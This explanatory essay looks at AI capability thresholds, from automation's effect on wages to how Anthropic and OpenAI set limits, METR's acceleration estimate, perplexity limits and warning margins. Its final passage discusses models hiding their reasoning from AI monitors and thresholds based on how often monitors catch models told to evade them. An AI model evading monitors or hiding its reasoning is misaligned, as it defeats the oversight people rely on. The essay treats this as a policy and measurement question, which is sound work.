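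In the United States, a June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and changes in employment. But a Stanford study published that August found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI lagged behind that of others their age, mostly because firms were hiring fewer of them. If that pattern holds, the lost jobs will be easy to miss, because most of the people affected will never have been hired.

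In the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, half of the call-centre workers who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into better-paid fields such as technical support and software.

### Why can automation raise pay in one job and lower it in another?

Even when AI clearly takes over part of a job, the people who do that job can end up better or worse off. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two jobs in which computers took over many routine tasks between 1980 and 2018.

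| Job in the United States | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 538,000 | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures allow for inflation. Accounting clerks became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid.

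Autor and Thompson's explanation is that computers removed the easier part of accounting clerks' work and the harder part of inventory clerks' work. Accounting clerks no longer had to record every transaction by hand, which left them with problems that require training. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so it paid better. Inventory clerks no longer had to compute prices and compile inventories, which had required expertise. They were left with tasks such as counting and stocking goods, which almost anyone can do, so more people could take the job and pay fell. Thompson gives taxi driving as another example in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. Satellite navigation made drivers' knowledge of the streets less valuable, so there are now more drivers and they earn less.

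To test this on 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of each job's tasks from 1977 and 2018. They treated rare, field-specific words in a task's description as a sign that it required specialised knowledge. Pay tended to rise and employment to fall in jobs that lost their easier tasks, and the reverse happened in jobs that lost their harder ones. The number of tasks mattered separately, and occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink.

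The results fit the theory well but don't rule out every alternative. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks might have fallen because computers made them so productive that employers needed fewer. The theory also assumes that people still have to do the remaining tasks, but in a few occupations automation left too few tasks for this assumption to hold. Autor and Thompson excluded four of these occupations, including telephone operators and textile machine operators, from some of their employment analyses as extreme cases.

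The effect on tax accountants depends on which tasks AI masters first. If it only enters figures from receipts, accountants will spend more of their time on difficult questions, and there may be fewer accountants, earning higher pay. If it answers the difficult questions and leaves people to collect documents and reassure clients, the job will be open to people with much less training. We couldn't predict either outcome just from knowing that AI outperforms the median accountant on average.

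In call centres, both could happen at once. A chatbot that handles simple requests leaves the hard calls to people, which should raise the pay of those who remain. An assistant that tells agents what to say should have the opposite effect, and in the 2025 study the least experienced workers gained most from AI's help. Automating simple requests also creates a problem for new recruits, who traditionally learn the job by handling them, according to The Straits Times.

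### What makes a threshold meaningful?

A threshold matters to society if crossing it changes what people can sensibly or legally do. For an accounting firm considering letting AI prepare and file tax returns, five properties determine whether a threshold matters.

| Property | What the firm needs to know |
|---|---|
| Quality | How good is a typical return compared with an accountant's? |
| Reliability | How often does the AI make a serious mistake, and how often does a checker miss it? |
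| Cost | What does a return cost once the firm has paid for checking and corrections? |
| Liability | Who pays if a wrong return gets through? |
| Permission | Do the law and the client allow AI to file without an accountant's approval? |

The median-expert threshold covers only the first of these. A better threshold for the firm would be the point where AI can legally file returns at a lower total cost than an accountant, including the expected cost of mistakes.

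Strength in one of the first four properties can make up for weakness in another. A cheap AI can be worth using even if it fails more often, as long as its failures are easy to catch, and an insurer may take on the risk of rare mistakes for a fee. But no improvement in price or quality can make up for a lack of permission. If the law requires an accountant to approve a return, a firm can't file it without that approval.

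Legal requirements can also make the effects of steady progress sudden. Suppose AI becomes cheaper than accountants for most returns in 2028, but the law requires an accountant's approval until 2032. For four years, AI would keep improving while firms still paid accountants to approve every return. When the law changed, many firms could stop at once, even without an unusual improvement in AI that year.

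## Should rules and warnings be tied to thresholds?

AI companies also set their own thresholds for when a model needs more safeguards or when to slow its development, even though the abilities that worry them grow fairly smoothly.

### Why a smooth curve needs a line

A company can expand some safeguards gradually, such as by adding staff to monitor a model's work. But it either releases a model or holds it back, and a curve alone doesn't show which to choose.

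A threshold fixed in advance is also harder to argue away. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a model has a strong reason to decide that one more point of capability is harmless, and it can say the same about the next point. If the company has published a limit, outsiders can object when the company exceeds it.

Tying rules to thresholds works less well when a company can change both itself, because the rules then bind it less tightly. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. A revision can make a policy stricter as well as weaker.

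### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes it as the point where AI's help doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Faster research could produce better AI, which would speed up research again and leave people less time to find and fix problems.

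In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so the public wording gave readers little idea of how close the company was.

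METR then studied Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. On 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the ECI, called the AECI.

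| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| AI's contribution alone | About 1.7 |

The last row follows from METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Going from the old pace to 1.9 times that pace is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. By METR's central figures, Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, but AI's help alone had not yet doubled it.

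Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. In a filing for its stock market listing, the company said that the decision reflected its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not evidence from the models it already had. A day before the announcement, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

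Anthropic was right not to wait for proof. If it had waited for METR's whole interval to be above 2, it would still have been waiting, even though the interval includes a speed-up of 2.8. But outsiders can't check the decision properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

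A threshold for pace has the further weakness that it depends on the test's scale. Rescaling a test can change whether progress has doubled, but not whether AI scores above the median expert. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a "speed limit" among the principles for legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. A law that set such a limit would have to specify the scale used to measure progress as well as the speed allowed.

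### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, instead call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people (*People must remain in control of the future*, 30 November 2026). Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest gauging capability by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

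Suppose two models are given "The accountant filed the" and predict the next three words, one at a time. The table shows the probability each model gives to the actual next word.

| Next word | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| tax | 25% | 40% |
| return | 50% | 80% |
| late | 12.5% | 25% |
| **Perplexity** | 4 | 2.3 |
| **Log-perplexity** | 1.39 | 0.84 |

A perplexity of 4 means that the older model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between four equally likely words. Its logarithm is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to each correct word:

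log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Some researchers use pre-training loss, where lower is better, to define emergent abilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that AI developers should use this loss to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. His essay includes OpenAI's own scores, which overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists as log-perplexities.

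| Log-perplexity | Model or ability |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

These scores form a curve, which doesn't by itself give companies a point at which to stop. Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on limits and promise not to cross them until they understand their models better. Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Altman and Brockman don't either, though they think it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They also don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal,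 Downes (2026) considers this equivalent to having no limits.

Choosing the threshold would be difficult. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Perplexity also doesn't compare models with people. A score of 0.76 doesn't show whether a model is better than the median mathematician, so a limit "relative to people" would also need other tests.

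### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of his examples. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical rule that no model may have a loss below 0.90.

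| Model | Loss | Capability (AECI) | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Yes |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |

The rule would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could change their scores by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. In an extreme example from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to any word containing it, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. Even without manipulation, scores are hard to compare because companies test on different text and split words into different pieces.

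The third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. In Ivanov's analysis of 19 downloadable reasoning models, newer models still gained 6.9 ECI points a year at a fixed perplexity, about half the pace of the best such models. If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. It could slow progress less if companies put all their effort into the later stage of training.

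These objections are strongest against a rule that uses perplexity alone, but Pachocki asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity is also useful as a warning because, as Kaplan acknowledges, it can help predict how strong a model will be after pre-training, before the company has spent money on the later stage. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls it a natural measure to track and limit. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

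### How far below the limit should a warning come?

Even a well-chosen limit is of little use if a company discovers that it has crossed it months ago. Suppose a rule sets a limit on the ECI, which has been rising by about 14 points a year, and a company tests its best model every three months. Between tests, the model can gain

14 × 3/12 = 3.5 points

A warning line must therefore be at least 3.5 points below the limit. If it were only two points below, a model could score just under the warning line on one test and over the limit on the next.

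The company also needs time to prepare safeguards after a warning, and the score may be too low. If *r* is the yearly gain, *I* the time between tests in years, *L* the time needed to respond and *e* the largest likely error, then

margin = r × (I + L) + e

| Situation | Margin needed |
|---|---|
| Tests every month | 1.2 points |
| Tests every three months | 3.5 points |
| Tests every three months, and safeguards take two months | 5.8 points |
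| The same, but the score may be 4.4 points too low | 10.2 points |
| Tests every three months, and progress doubles to 28 points a year | 7 points |

The 4.4-point error is realistic, because Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154.0 with an interval that extends up to 158.4. A 10.2-point margin equals almost nine months of progress, so the company would have to prepare for a danger that might still be most of a year away, or delay a model that was safe to release.

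A fixed margin can also become too small. When ECI growth nearly doubled in 2024, a two-point margin that had covered three months of progress would have covered only seven weeks. Progress comes in jumps because companies release models one at a time. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record by five points in a single release, more than the basic margin covers. Companies therefore need to test models during training as well as before release.

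### Forecasts and the burden of proof

Acting on a forecast, as Anthropic did, is another way to get an early warning. If progress is steady at 14 points a year, a rule that applies six months before the expected crossing is the same as a seven-point margin. Unlike a fixed margin, a forecast can account for progress speeding up. But forecast dates are often wrong by months, and a company that makes its own forecast can choose convenient assumptions.

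The rule also has to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. Someone who claims that AI outperforms accountants should have to show that the whole confidence interval is above the human score. For a danger, it makes more sense to apply safeguards unless the whole interval is below the limit. METR's interval for Anthropic's speed-up, 1.5 to 2.8, includes 2, so it doesn't settle whether progress has doubled. If doubling were the limit, that result would trigger safeguards under the second standard but not the first.

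OpenAI faced a similar situation with hacking in August 2026, when it announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest danger rating in its safety framework, in one of its models. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post for the campaign group ControlAI, describes the announcement and cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for these ratings. A precautionary rule gives little protection if nobody is responsible for applying it.

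Using several indicators makes a rule harder to game, but the company has to decide how to combine them. Suppose each of three independent tests has a 30% chance of missing a real danger and a 10% chance of a false alarm. If one positive test is enough to trigger safeguards, the chance of missing the danger falls to about 3%, but the chance of a false alarm rises to 27%. If all three must be positive, false alarms almost disappear, but the chance of missing the danger rises to 66%. In practice, tests often fail for the same reason, so a second or third test adds less protection than these figures suggest.

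Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data. That would make the numbers harder to manipulate, though METR's experience shows that access doesn't guarantee publication. Kinniment and colleagues report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so the tests may also become less reliable.

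### When the median expert is the wrong line

The median expert is a useful benchmark for someone choosing an accountant, but many dangers have no particular connection with that level, and some can arise well below it. Suppose a skilled fraudster sends 100 messages a day and fools one person in a thousand, while an AI fools only one in four thousand but sends 100,000. The AI is a quarter as persuasive but fools 250 times as many people. A threshold based on the quality of a single message would miss this danger.

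AI can also greatly speed up a team's research by taking over only some of its tasks, even if the team still needs every member. METR (2026) raised this problem in May in its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was very low, but found that Anthropic had overlooked large speed-ups before full automation in its argument. METR also asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

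Other dangers may arise only well above the median expert. A bank's defences already have to withstand attacks by ordinary professional hackers, so an AI at that level may add little risk if it works at the same speed and scale. The danger is much greater if AI can find flaws that the bank's best specialists have missed. A rule that applied at the median would impose its strictest safeguards too early, and people might stop taking it seriously before they needed it.

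Some dangerous abilities have no median expert to compare a model with. No profession practises hiding its reasoning from an AI monitor, for example, so a human baseline wouldn't help to decide when a model has become too good at it. A company could instead base the threshold on how often its monitors catch a model that has been told to evade them. If it needs them to catch 99% of attempts, it should act before the rate falls below 99%, regardless of how well the model does professional work.
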